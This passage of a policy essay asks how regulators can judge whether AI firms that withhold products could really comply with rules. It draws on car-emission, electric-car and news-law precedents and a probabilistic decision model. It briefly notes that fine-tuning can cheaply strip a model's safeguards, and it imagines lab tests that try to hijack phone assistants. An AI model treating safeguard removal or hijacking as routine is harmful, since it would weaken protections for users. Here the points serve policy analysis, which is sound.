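Good evidence that a developer opened a model because a rule looked unmeetable would be an internal document or public statement showing that it had planned to keep the model closed and changed its mind because of the rule. None of the companies in the disputes over ChatGPT, Llama or Siri AI opened a model for that reason. Meta did almost the reverse, responding to legal trouble by withholding open models from European developers.

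With no documented case, the argument rests on incentives. The exemption makes an open release slightly cheaper than a closed one, so some developers may choose it for that reason. This is most plausible for a small company outside the EU that was already undecided between the two. It would save the cost of a European representative and two sets of documents, which could matter to a team of ten people. A large developer would save the same paperwork but might lose a lot of income, because competitors could host its model and sell access to it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

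A developer could get more out of the exemption by training a very large model, keeping it in-house and using it to teach a smaller one (distillation). Under the Commission's guidelines, the operations used to train the larger model don't count towards the smaller model's total, though operations used to generate private training data do. The developer could then publish the smaller model under the exemption and keep the larger one for internal use, where it is disputed whether the rules apply. The Commission could still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk if it were capable enough.

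Meta, the company best known for publishing its models' weights, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when the exemption had been available for eight months. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. European law on general-purpose models was almost the same in both months, so even if it pushes developers towards openness, it can't alone explain why Meta treated the two models differently.

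Two pieces of evidence support the incentive, but both are weak. Meta released Glimmer in the same month that the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It also chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the restrictions that disqualify a model from the exemption. Llama's licence had such a restriction, since it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A company that wanted the exemption would drop that requirement.

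But Meta more likely wanted to win developers back from Chinese competitors, which would have led it to make the same change. If Meta trained Glimmer with more than 10²⁵ operations, the exemption is unlikely to have influenced the decision, because Glimmer would probably not have qualified.

### Duties that assume the developer is still in control

Open weights can create a mismatch between what a rule requires and what a developer can do. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a fault or switch the model off. After it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with copies other people run. It can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

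Some of the AI Act's duties fit open models badly. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing risks and report serious incidents, but the developer of an open model may learn of an incident only from the news. Providers must also protect the model against theft, which makes little sense once anyone can download it. The Code of Practice sensibly lets developers stop protecting the weights when they publish them.

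The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model, but neither a recall nor a deletion order would remove copies people had already downloaded.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used in the original training. For the larger Canadian model, that would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of this, so the person who does it wouldn't become responsible as a provider under the Act. The original developer has to consider beforehand that someone might remove the safeguards, although it can't control who does.

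California's vetoed SB 1047 raised the same problem more directly. Early drafts required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which could include copies and modified versions on other people's computers. No developer of an open model could have promised to shut those down.

Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed the definition of a shutdown so that a developer had to be able to stop training the model and shut down the copies and derivatives it controlled. An open developer could do this easily, but the shutdown rule no longer offered any protection against copies the developer had already released.

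The bill's treatment of modified models also changed. An early draft counted a modified copy as a derivative of the original, however much work another company had put into it. The final version made the other company responsible if it used enough computing power and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives wouldn't cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

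Supporters of such rules can reply that a developer has full control of its model before release. It can fine-tune the model to remove the safeguards, as a malicious user might, and test what the result can do. This would be cheap compared with the $100 million or more it took to train a model covered by the bill. According to Stan, the European Commission's powers since August 2026 include evaluating models before release, so it can also take part at this stage.

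This is a good answer to the claim that open developers had no way to comply with the final bill, but some difficulty remains. Tests before release can't cover every tool that someone may connect to the model two years later. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, so developers didn't have to predict everything. But they couldn't be sure in advance how much testing a court would consider reasonable, which is ordinary legal uncertainty.

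If the tests had shown that a modified model could help someone build a weapon, the developer would have had to keep the weights private. The bill would effectively have banned open release of that model, though the developer might still have been able to offer it through an API with safeguards and monitoring. Whether that restriction is fair depends on how one weighs the danger against the benefits of open models, and the developer's ability to comply doesn't settle the question.

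Mistakenly releasing open weights is also harder to correct than mistakenly withholding a product. A company that keeps a model out of Europe for a year because it misread the law can still launch it afterwards, though Europeans will have lost a year of access. But if the company publishes weights that turn out to be dangerous, neither it nor a regulator can get all the copies back. A developer that can't tell what the law requires therefore has good reason to delay an open release longer than it would delay an app.

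Publishing a model's weights is also a poor bargaining tactic. A firm that withholds a product can offer to launch it in return for a weaker rule, and can withdraw it again if the talks go badly. Once the firm has published the weights, it can no longer offer to release them or threaten to take them back.

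## What happened when other industries said a rule could not be met?

Most disputes over AI rules are too recent for anyone to know whether the firms could have complied. Other industries have longer records, but the evidence from them is mixed. American carmakers in the 1970s won a delay and then mass-produced the device they had said wasn't ready. California required electric cars before the batteries were good enough and had to relax the requirement. Meta removed news from its platforms in two countries over money rather than technical feasibility.

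### Carmakers and the Clean Air Act

In 1970, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make carmakers cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust of 1975 model-year cars to at least 90% below the 1970 limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the new limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

Congress deliberately asked for more than existing technology could do. It had some reason to distrust the industry, because the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. But it also let carmakers apply for a one-year suspension. The EPA could grant one only if four conditions held:

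- The suspension was essential to the public interest.
- The carmakers had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The applicant had established that effective technology wasn't available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, did not indicate that it was.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in spring 1972. Only one of the 500 test vehicles in the evidence had met both limits, and nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 system for 50,000 miles. The EPA still refused because it predicted that catalytic converters, which use a metal such as platinum to turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, would be good enough by 1975.

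For its prediction, the EPA estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". It used an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a hypothetical car emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, which is a pass, while the Academy's would give 0.75 grams, almost twice the limit.

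The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, divided the burden of proof in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The carmakers held the test data, so they had to show that they more likely than not couldn't comply, and the failed tests were enough. The EPA could answer with a prediction, but it had to show that its method was reliable, because only the EPA could explain its assumptions. The court found that it hadn't. The court especially doubted the EPA's prediction for General Motors, which had barely tested the kind of converter the EPA preferred. The EPA had combined exhaust data from a General Motors engine with results from converters fitted mainly to Fords.

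However, the court rejected the carmakers' argument that technology was "available" only if it existed when they applied, because they had about two years before production to keep improving their systems. The court was also inclined to accept that carmakers might have to sell fewer models and engine types, as long as people could still buy enough new cars.

The D.C. Circuit also rejected an EPA official's argument that refusing the suspension was safer because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court reasoned that a year's delay would add little pollution, since 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones, while a late relaxation would hurt the best-prepared firm. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the cleaner cars of the time drove worse. If Ford had retooled for the strict limits and the EPA had then relaxed them for General Motors,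 Ford would have been stuck selling the worse cars.

The court sent the suspension decision back to the EPA and gave it 60 days to decide again. In April 1973 the EPA suspended the limits for a year and set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter limits in California. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 cars.

Each side could claim to have been right. Less than two years after the ruling, carmakers were selling millions of cars with converters, which suggests that they could do more than they had admitted. But the interim hydrocarbon limit was more than three and a half times the original, and after further delays the original limits took effect only in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Around the time of the ruling, Honda had shown in EPA tests that a small car with its new engine could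 meet the 1975 limits without a converter. This is good evidence that the limits weren't impossible to meet, but weaker evidence that Detroit's carmakers could have met them by 1975 across their much heavier range.

### California's electric car quotas

In 1990, the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. Each firm had a quota, set as a share of its production for California.

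| Model years | Quota set in 1990 | Quota after March 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 2% | None |
| 2001–2002 | 5% | None |
| 2003 onwards | 10% | 10% |

The California Air Resources Board didn't know whether the technology would be ready, so it promised to review the rule every two years. For the 1996 review it appointed four battery experts, who visited nine manufacturers. According to the Board's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* (1996), the experts found that only older types of battery, mainly lead-acid, would be ready for 1998. They also found that better batteries, which would give a car a range of more than 100 miles and last about five years, could reach production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong.

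The carmakers could build electric cars, though perhaps not quite enough to meet the 2% quota. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, they told the Board in confidence that they could make more than 14,000 a year from 1998. The Board estimated that the 5% quota would mean about 50,000 cars in 2001, so the 2% quota would have meant roughly 20,000 if the market was the same size.

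Finding buyers was a bigger problem. The carmakers' research estimated demand for electric cars with 1998 technology at less than 1% of sales, while a study at the University of California, Davis, found enough demand to meet even the 5% quota. A carmaker could have cut prices until the cars sold, but the Board feared that disappointed early buyers would discourage others from buying the better cars that came later.

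The Board therefore dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. In return, the seven companies signed agreements to sell cleaner conventional cars across the country from 2001, three years before federal law could require it. They also agreed to test advanced batteries in cars on the road and to show the Board their product plans every two years.

Some critics accused the carmakers and the oil industry of running a covert campaign to discredit electric cars. The Board replied that it had relied on its own assessment of the technology. This is fairly convincing, because its experts had spoken to battery makers as well as carmakers, and battery makers had an incentive to sound optimistic. The carmakers may well have been campaigning too, but the batteries weren't ready.

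The extra five years weren't enough. *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) reports that in 1998 the Board began giving partial credit for very clean cars that still had some emissions. The Board then halved the 2003 requirement to 2% of sales, apparently because batteries were still too expensive and limited, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001). General Motors and DaimlerChrysler won a federal injunction in 2002 with the Justice Department's support. Automotive Fleet (2003) reports that by March 2003 the Board was proposing to let companies sell more hybrids and fuel-cell cars instead of battery cars. Electric cars didn't reach 10% of new sales in California until the early 2020s.

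The quotas were therefore a mismatched mandate, mainly because of their deadlines. The experts still found that the rule had substantially accelerated investment in advanced batteries, and nearly all the interested parties agreed that electric cars would have developed more slowly without it. But the retreat hurt electric vehicle businesses that had counted on the 1998 deadline, and the Board admitted that some of them might fail.

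The Board also based its new date on the experts' most optimistic scenario, which left a margin of only two or three years for delays. A regulator that extends a deadline to the earliest date firms might be ready will probably have to extend it again. It is harder to say whether the Board should have held firm, because its retreat left the strict quotas untested. They might have produced better batteries sooner, or a lot of unsold cars.

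### Paying for news in Australia and Canada

The Australian and Canadian news laws were meant to make large platforms pay publishers for news that appeared on their services. Meta could clearly have complied with both, because complying meant paying money.

Australia's draft law required platforms to bargain with publishers and let an arbitrator choose between the two sides' final offers if they couldn't agree. Facebook (now Meta) blocked news for Australian users in February 2021. It also blocked the pages of some health departments and emergency services, which made the withdrawal more alarming.

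Within a week, the government offered amendments and Facebook agreed to restore news. Under the amendments, the treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice before applying the law to it, and mediation would come before arbitration. Facebook then signed deals with several large publishers, and the government did not apply the law's bargaining rules to it. The withdrawal worked as a bargaining tactic, though publishers also got money. In March 2024, Meta announced that it wouldn't renew its Australian deals.

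Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August, months before the law took effect. The Canadian government didn't weaken the law enough to satisfy Meta, and the block was still in place more than two years later. The law covers only platforms that make news available, so the block also freed Meta from paying.

Google had also threatened to remove links to Canadian news, but it settled in November 2023. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single organisation that shares the money among publishers. Officials had estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million. In return, Google was exempted from bargaining with publishers one by one. Its threat probably helped it get a smaller and more predictable bill.

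The two companies' different choices make sense given what each would lose by dropping news. Meta said in 2024 that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Google would have had a harder time without news, since people expect a search engine to find it. Meta also had reason to worry about precedent, because Canada had modelled its law on Australia's and other countries were considering similar laws.

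Meta's years without news in its Canadian apps aren't evidence that the law was unworkable, because Meta could have paid at any time and leaving news out cost it little.

### How accurate are forecasts of compliance costs?

The record of past cost forecasts helps in judging firms' claims that a rule would be ruinously expensive. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' predictions for 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, it was either about right or impossible to judge.

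An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), describes the method in detail for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution or workplace safety. The researchers looked for rules with both a regulator's cost forecast and a fairly detailed study afterwards, usually by an independent analyst. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's margin of error, or within 25% of a single predicted figure.

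An industry can spend less on a rule than forecast because compliance was cheaper than expected or because many firms didn't comply. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters, or $20 million in total. The total would fall to $10 million if better filters cost only $100,000, and the public would still get all the clean air it was promised. It would also fall to $10 million if half the factories ignored the rule, but then the public would get only half the benefit. Spending on a 1970s rule on coke ovens was far below the forecast largely because many plants didn't fully comply.

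For this reason, Harrington and colleagues also compared the cost per unit of pollution reduced. On that measure, estimates by the two main federal agencies in the study, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), were often accurate and were too low about as often as too high, so the popular belief that rules always turn out cheaper than expected is only partly right.

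By contrast, regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, probably because these rules let firms look for the cheapest way to comply. For example, early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 permits were trading at about $150. Operators of some power plants had found that their old boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal than expected.

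New technology was an important reason for the overestimates. OSHA's limits on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, cost a quarter or less of the forecast, partly because a better production process reached the market within a year. But regulators can't count on new technology arriving. Lead smelters never got the new equipment OSHA had expected and protected workers mainly with respirators and other gear.

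Harrington and colleagues also found that costs were overestimated for reasons that had little to do with invention. Agencies sometimes softened a rule after estimating its cost. They sometimes deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost so that the rule would survive a court challenge. Firms also complained loudly when an estimate was too low but had no reason to correct one that was too high.

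More recent work supports the point that it is hard to predict how firms will comply with a rule. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected.

These studies are limited evidence about firms' honesty, because the 28 forecasts came from regulators, not from the industries they regulated. A 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared industry forecasts of pollution control spending with the EPA's and found that industry overestimated by somewhat more than the EPA did. The comparison is rough because it relied on totals for whole industries.

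Frequent overestimates don't prove bias either. If a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million, its expected cost is $100 million. That forecast is unbiased, but it will be too high four times out of five. The sample also leaves out rules that legislators abandon as unworkable, because they never produce an actual cost to study.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

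The car cases suggest checking whether a working example already exists. In 1972 carmakers had converters on test cars but still needed to make them durable and mass-produce them. In 1990 nobody had a battery that would satisfy most drivers. Apple's request for 18 months to open the iPhone to rival assistants looks more like the converter problem, since Apple said it had already designed a solution. A law requiring chatbots never to make a false statement about anyone would be more like the battery problem, or harder, because nobody knows what a solution would look like.

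AI rules could divide the burden of proof as *International Harvester* did. A developer knows what it has tried and how its tests went, so it should produce that evidence. A regulator that predicts the developer will be able to comply anyway should explain why. The statute's one-year suspension, which depended on good-faith effort, is another possible model.

But the court had an agreed measurement, which many AI disputes lack. Carmakers and the EPA argued about the lead in petrol and how fast converters wore out, but both accepted that 0.41 grams per mile was a pass and 0.75 was a fail. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks has no equivalent unit. Two competent teams could test the same model for its ability to help with a cyberattack, get different results, and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If a developer claimed that it couldn't meet the duty, or that it already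 had, a court would have little to check the claim against.

Some AI duties are easier to check than a general duty to make a model safe. An inspector can test whether a generated image carries a machine-readable mark, or whether a rival assistant responds to its wake word while the phone's screen is off. The experience of older industries is a better guide to these duties than to the general one.

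The cost studies apply less well to AI. They give regulators some reason to expect that AI firms will find cheaper ways to comply, especially if a rule sets a goal and leaves the method open. But the studies mostly concern physical equipment and fixed targets, such as a limit on carbon monoxide emissions. A new AI model may have abilities that last year's safety tests weren't designed to find, so compliance could become more expensive even as individual tests get cheaper.

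AI firms can also leave a market more easily than the carmakers could. The carmakers couldn't abandon the American one, and the EPA couldn't realistically shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. The carmakers had to apply for a suspension and submit their test results. A company that withholds an AI feature can wait, as Meta has done with news in Canada, and doesn't have to give the regulator any evidence about whether it could comply.

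## How can a regulator tell the two apart, and what should it do?

A regulator can often estimate whether a departing firm could have complied, even without seeing its records. It can look at what the firm says about the obstacle, what its rivals do, how much business it gives up and what brings it back. Any of this evidence can mislead, usually in predictable ways.

### What the firm says is in the way

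A firm that has tried to comply can normally name the clause that stopped it and describe what went wrong. In June 2026 Apple gave a fairly detailed account, but it named only the Digital Markets Act (DMA), not the specific article. It said regulators would require it to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing control.

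Detail is useful mainly because other people can check it. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) writes that the Commission's April draft for Android would let rival assistants control apps "under user supervision". That is milder than what Apple described, but the draft applied only to Google, and officials may have asked Apple for something else in private.

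Good lawyers can write a precise but misleading complaint about a rule the firm could easily meet, and a vague complaint, like Meta's in 2024, may be honest if the law itself is unclear.

A firm that intends to comply can usually say when it will. Apple's 18-month plan counts in its favour because the Commission could have held the company to it. Intermediate dates make a plan more convincing, because a regulator can discover within months that the firm isn't keeping to it. But a firm can pad its dates or start late on purpose. Lacking a plan doesn't prove bad faith. A firm that must guarantee its chatbot will never state a falsehood would be wrong to promise a completion date, because nobody can schedule an invention.

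### What rivals and other markets show

If a comparable rival complies, firms can probably meet the rule, but the regulator has to check that the rival is complying and not merely selling its product. Google is the obvious comparison for Apple, but it launched Gemini before giving rivals equal access to Android. Its launch shows that a gatekeeper could take the legal risk, but it isn't evidence that one could open its system in time.

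Rivals can also face different costs under the same rule. Scott Morton points out that Apple favours powerful hardware that processes personal data on the device, while some competitors sell cheaper phones and rely more on the cloud. She thinks access to on-device processing may be the hardest part to regulate, because it is closely tied to each manufacturer's strategy.

Checking where else the firm offers the product can help a regulator isolate the effect of its rule. If the product is also missing where the rule doesn't apply, as Meta's Muse agent was in October, something else is probably holding it back. If the firm sells it in a country with a similar law, the wording of the law probably isn't the obstacle, though stricter enforcement might be.

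A history of delays under one law is harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, which relays a Reuters report, notes that Apple had already blamed the DMA for postponing several features in the EU, including iPhone mirroring on the Mac, live translation on AirPods and some location features in Maps. A firm using delays as pressure would build up such a record, but so would one that met the same engineering problem each time it connected something new to the iPhone.

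A regulator can also check how closely the withdrawal matches what the rule covers. Apple's withholding of Siri AI matches the DMA well in the devices affected but less well in the features, since Apple held back its writing tools along with the riskier functions. A close match mainly shows which law prompted the withdrawal. It is weak evidence that the firm cannot comply, because a firm that was bargaining would also want officials to notice which law it objects to. A poor match can have an innocent explanation if the features share code.

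### What the firm gives up, and what brings it back

What a withdrawal costs the company is more informative. In the earlier invented example, a costly withdrawal raised the estimated chance that the rule was unmeetable from 30% to 77%, while a cheap one raised it to only 41% and a threat to 39%.

By withholding Siri AI in the EU, Apple loses only the customers who would have bought an iPhone because of it, and nobody outside Apple has a good estimate of how many there are. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, according to PYMNTS, but that figure overstates the loss because it includes countries outside the EU and Apple still sells iPhones in the EU. Scott Morton expects that Apple won't want to wait too long before selling Europeans phones with the new Siri. If she is right, the cost grows with time and a long delay is better evidence than a short one,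 at least until the 18 months that Apple said it needed have passed.

The best evidence of why a firm stayed out is usually what brings it back, but the regulator has to decide before seeing it. If the firm returns under an unchanged rule and actually complies, it could meet the rule, at least by then. If it returns shortly after the regulator issues guidance, the obstacle was probably uncertainty about the rule. If it returns just after finishing engineering work, it probably needed time.

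A firm that returns after a concession was not necessarily bluffing, because a firm facing an unmeetable rule could lawfully return only after a concession. The regulator has to look at what the concession changed. If it removed the requirement the firm had called impossible, the firm may have been telling the truth. Facebook, by contrast, restored news in Australia after amendments that improved its bargaining position but solved no technical problem.

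Guidance can also be hard to distinguish from a concession. If Apple launched Siri AI on terms like those in the final Android decision, the Commission could reasonably call those terms a clarification, and Apple could reasonably call them a concession.

### The four cases side by side

| | OpenAI, 2023 threat | Meta, multimodal Llama | Apple, Siri AI | Woebot, closed app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the exact clause and obstacle? | Classification named, obstacle vague | Law named, uncertainty blamed | Obstacle detailed, article not named | FDA authorisation |
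| Comparable rivals comply? | Unknown, law unfinished | Mistral released a similar model, compliance unknown | Unknown, Google's main deadline is August 2027 | No authorised AI rival |
| Same conduct elsewhere? | Unknown | No, planned a UK release | No, launched in the UK | Closed the app entirely |
| Matches the rule's scope? | Nothing withdrawn | Loosely | By device, not by feature | Yes |
| Cost to the firm? | Almost none | Low | Unknown, probably low | High |
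| Dated plan? | None | None known | 18 months, start of work unknown | None |
| Return? | Threat retracted in two days, draft unchanged | New open model in 2026, long after clarification | Not by early December 2026 | No |

Woebot has the strongest case that the rules had a real gap, since it gave up its main product and no competitor had shown how to meet the rules. OpenAI has the weakest, because it withdrew its threat before anyone had changed the draft. Apple's case falls between them, and the Commission could answer some of the open questions by asking for the company's records.

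A regulator should weigh the answers rather than count them, because some are much stronger evidence than others. It can do this by converting its estimate into odds and adjusting them for each answer. Suppose the chance that the rule is unmeetable stands at 41%, or odds of about 0.69 to 1, after a withdrawal that cost the firm little. The firm then presents a detailed plan. If firms that can't comply do this twice as often as firms that could, the odds double to 1.37 and the chance rises to 58%. Next the regulator finds a comparable rival that appears to comply. If it would find one only a fifth as often when the rule is unmeetable, the odds fall to 0.27 and the chance to about 22%, because the rival is stronger evidence than the withdrawal and the plan together.

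The calculation works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The same lawyers may write a firm's complaint, its plan and its press release, and a regulator that counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would become too confident.

### Two ways to be wrong

If a regulator insists on a rule that a developer cannot meet, the public loses the product and is no safer. The public loses protection if the regulator instead weakens a rule that the developer could have met. The right choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

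Let *p* be the chance that the rule is unmeetable, *H* the loss from insisting wrongly and *K* the loss from yielding wrongly. Insisting costs *pH* on average, and yielding costs (1 − *p*)*K*. The regulator should revise the rule when insisting costs more, which happens when

*p* > *K* / (*H* + *K*).

If *H* is 6 and *K* is 4, the threshold is 40%. At a 30% chance that the rule is unmeetable, the expected loss is 1.8 from insisting and 2.8 from yielding, so the regulator should keep the rule. At 50%, the expected loss is 3 from insisting and 2 from yielding, so the regulator should revise the rule.

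On these figures, a threat would leave the regulator just below the threshold, at 39%, and a cheap withdrawal would put it just above, at 41%. Nobody can estimate such chances to within two percentage points, so a regulator that close to the threshold should look for more evidence. The costly withdrawal, at 77%, is far enough above the threshold to justify a revision unless *K* is much larger than *H*.

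*H* includes the cost of delays to citizens and businesses. *K* is often harder to estimate, but Scott Morton gives a reason to think it is large in the DMA disputes. She argues that the market for AI assistants could soon "tip" towards a single firm, and that American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance in search, largely without success. If a temporary exemption could have such lasting effects, *K* might be 14 instead of 4, which would raise the threshold to 70%. The Commission could then reasonably refuse one even if it believed that Apple probably couldn't comply in time.

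But she acknowledges that Google now faces strong competitors in AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An 18-month delay in opening one company's phones may not tip such a market, so a *K* of 14 could be much too high.

Asked about retaliation by regulated firms, the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* argues that the EU market is large and resilient and that the benefits of the DMA outweigh the risks. This amounts to judging that *K* is large compared with *H* for the Act as a whole, so it can't settle whether one deadline for one feature is worth keeping.

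The formula leaves out how yielding affects future disputes. If a regulator yields to one firm, others may threaten to leave too, which raises *K*. The formula also includes only two choices, insisting and yielding, although a regulator can often do something more specific.

### Fitting the remedy to the cause

If firms can't tell how to comply, the regulator should explain how. Under the DMA, the Commission can do this through a specification decision, which sets out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty. The Android decision is an example. It binds Google without accusing it of a breach or fining it, and the Commission reached it in less than six months, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

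The European Commission has done the same for Apple. It says its earlier decisions explained how the iPhone should work with other companies' smartwatches, headphones and headsets. A similar decision for AI assistants would test Apple's explanation. If Apple still withheld the release after learning exactly what it had to build, uncertainty could no longer be the main reason.

If nobody knows how to comply, guidance won't help. The regulator needs standards, research or both, and should bring the duty into force only when a usable method exists. Until then, it can require firms to use the best method available and report how often it fails. The regulator can sometimes help by supplying the method. In a second decision on the same day, the Commission told Google how to anonymise the search data it must share with competitors, using a method developed with internal and external privacy experts.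 The Commission can amend the method if independent evaluators find problems.

A firm that knows how to comply but needs longer should get an extension with a fixed end date, and safeguards in the meantime. The carmakers that won an extra year under the Clean Air Act, for example, still had to meet interim limits. For Siri AI, the Commission could let Apple launch each function on the iPhone as soon as Apple opened that function to rivals. Apple might begin with the writing tools and leave actions across apps until last. Rivals would never be at a disadvantage, and Apple would have a reason to finish early. This would fail if the functions were too closely connected to launch separately, in which case Apple could show that to the Commission's engineers.

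The remedy for unwillingness is enforcement. The European Commission says it can fine a gatekeeper that repeatedly breaks the DMA up to 20% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $63 million a day at the rate of Apple's sales last quarter. But a withdrawal leaves the regulator with little to enforce against, because a company doesn't break the duty to share Siri AI's functions by not offering Siri AI.

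Enforcement against a tactical exit therefore mostly means keeping the rule and applying it to the firms that stayed. Leniency toward them rewards firms that launch first and deal with the law later. Apple could fairly complain if Google missed its August 2027 deadline and the regulator did nothing.

### Checking the firm's account

Outsiders have little more than press statements from Apple and the Commission, so they can't check much of what each says about the other. AsktheEU's *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"* records that the Commission's competition department refused a request for its correspondence with Apple about Siri AI and for the minutes of meetings on the Trusted System Agent, the intermediary that Apple proposed for rival assistants. The refusal may have been justified, because the papers could contain trade secrets or information that would help attackers.

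The regulator can read a firm's internal records in confidence, and it should ask for those the firm would have produced even without a dispute. Dated design documents show when work began, staffing records show how seriously the firm took it, and the results of failed tests show what it tried. Two years of such records would be hard to invent after a dispute had started. If a firm claims to have worked on a problem for two years but has almost no records, that is evidence against the claim. The regulator can then publish a summary that explains its conclusion without exposing the design.

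Under the DMA, gatekeepers are already expected to justify their security measures, and firms sometimes persuade the European Commission with evidence. The Commission says it decided not to designate Microsoft for Bing, Apple for iMessage or Samsung for its browser after the companies substantiated their claims that these services were not gatekeepers.

A regulator can use independent testers to check claims that it can't settle from documents. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 attempts to hijack each of three setups on a test iPhone. It succeeds 20 times against Siri AI, 30 times against a rival that uses Apple's intermediary and 150 times against the same rival with direct access. Those results would support Apple's case for the intermediary. If the rival were hijacked no more often with direct access, the intermediary would look unnecessary. The comparison matters more than the totals,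 because the DMA requires equal access and no assistant is perfectly safe. The results would still cover only the attacks that the laboratory tried.

In a September 2025 submission to the Commission's review of the DMA, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the law or, failing that, to have it enforced by an independent agency required to consult the EU's data protection and cybersecurity agencies. Apple was therefore seeking a much weaker regime less than nine months before it announced the Siri AI delay, which fits the theory that it is using the delay as leverage. But consulting the cybersecurity agency is sensible whoever proposes it, and the Commission could ask that agency to test the Trusted System Agent without conceding anything else.

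The Android decision makes limited use of independent checks. The Hacker News reports that outside certifiers will test assistants for free, and that Google must accept their certificates and can't revoke them. But Google chooses the certifiers, sets their terms and can remove them. The terms must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, but a certifier that depends on Google for its status might hesitate to approve an assistant that Google dislikes.

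The decision also gives Google a way to object without withdrawing anything. If Google thinks a function such as continuous access to the camera and microphone needs stricter control, it can send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission may add the function to the list that requires certification. Because a firm with a real security problem has good reason to use such a route, a firm's claim is less believable if it ignores the route and complains to the press instead.

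### A safety duty firms can meet and one they can't

The same tests help with rules on dangerous AI models. Suppose a legislature is choosing whether to require developers of the most powerful models to publish a risk framework and follow it, or to prove before release that their models can never cause catastrophic harm.

Firms can clearly meet the first duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, all of which call for developers to publish a safety framework, assess their model's risks and take measures to reduce them. An inspector can check whether a framework exists and compare it with the developer's internal records. If a developer left California over such a duty while its rivals stayed, it probably could have complied. But developers largely decide what their frameworks require, so a developer could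 promise very little and still comply.

No known method would satisfy the second duty, because testing can reveal a danger but can't prove that none exists. Suppose testers try 30,000 times to make a model cause serious harm and never succeed. They could then be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 10,000. At that rate, a model that received a billion similar requests could still cause serious harm 100,000 times. This estimate also assumes that future requests resemble the tests, and attackers will look for requests that don't. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from an exit over this duty that it couldn't have known in advance.

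Legislators have options between these two. According to CSIS, Illinois has approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires developers to use independent evaluators. Legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before those bills became law. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Developers can probably meet the Illinois requirement if there are enough qualified evaluators, since five large AI companies already let a US government centre test models before release. If there are too few evaluators, more time would fix the shortage.

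The US government briefly considered something closer to the second duty. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which powerful models would be released only once "proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme to give the government early access. CSIS finds a similar pattern in the states, where the most demanding proposals failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Industry opposition could have produced this pattern even if firms were able to meet the stricter rules, so it isn't good evidence that they couldn't.

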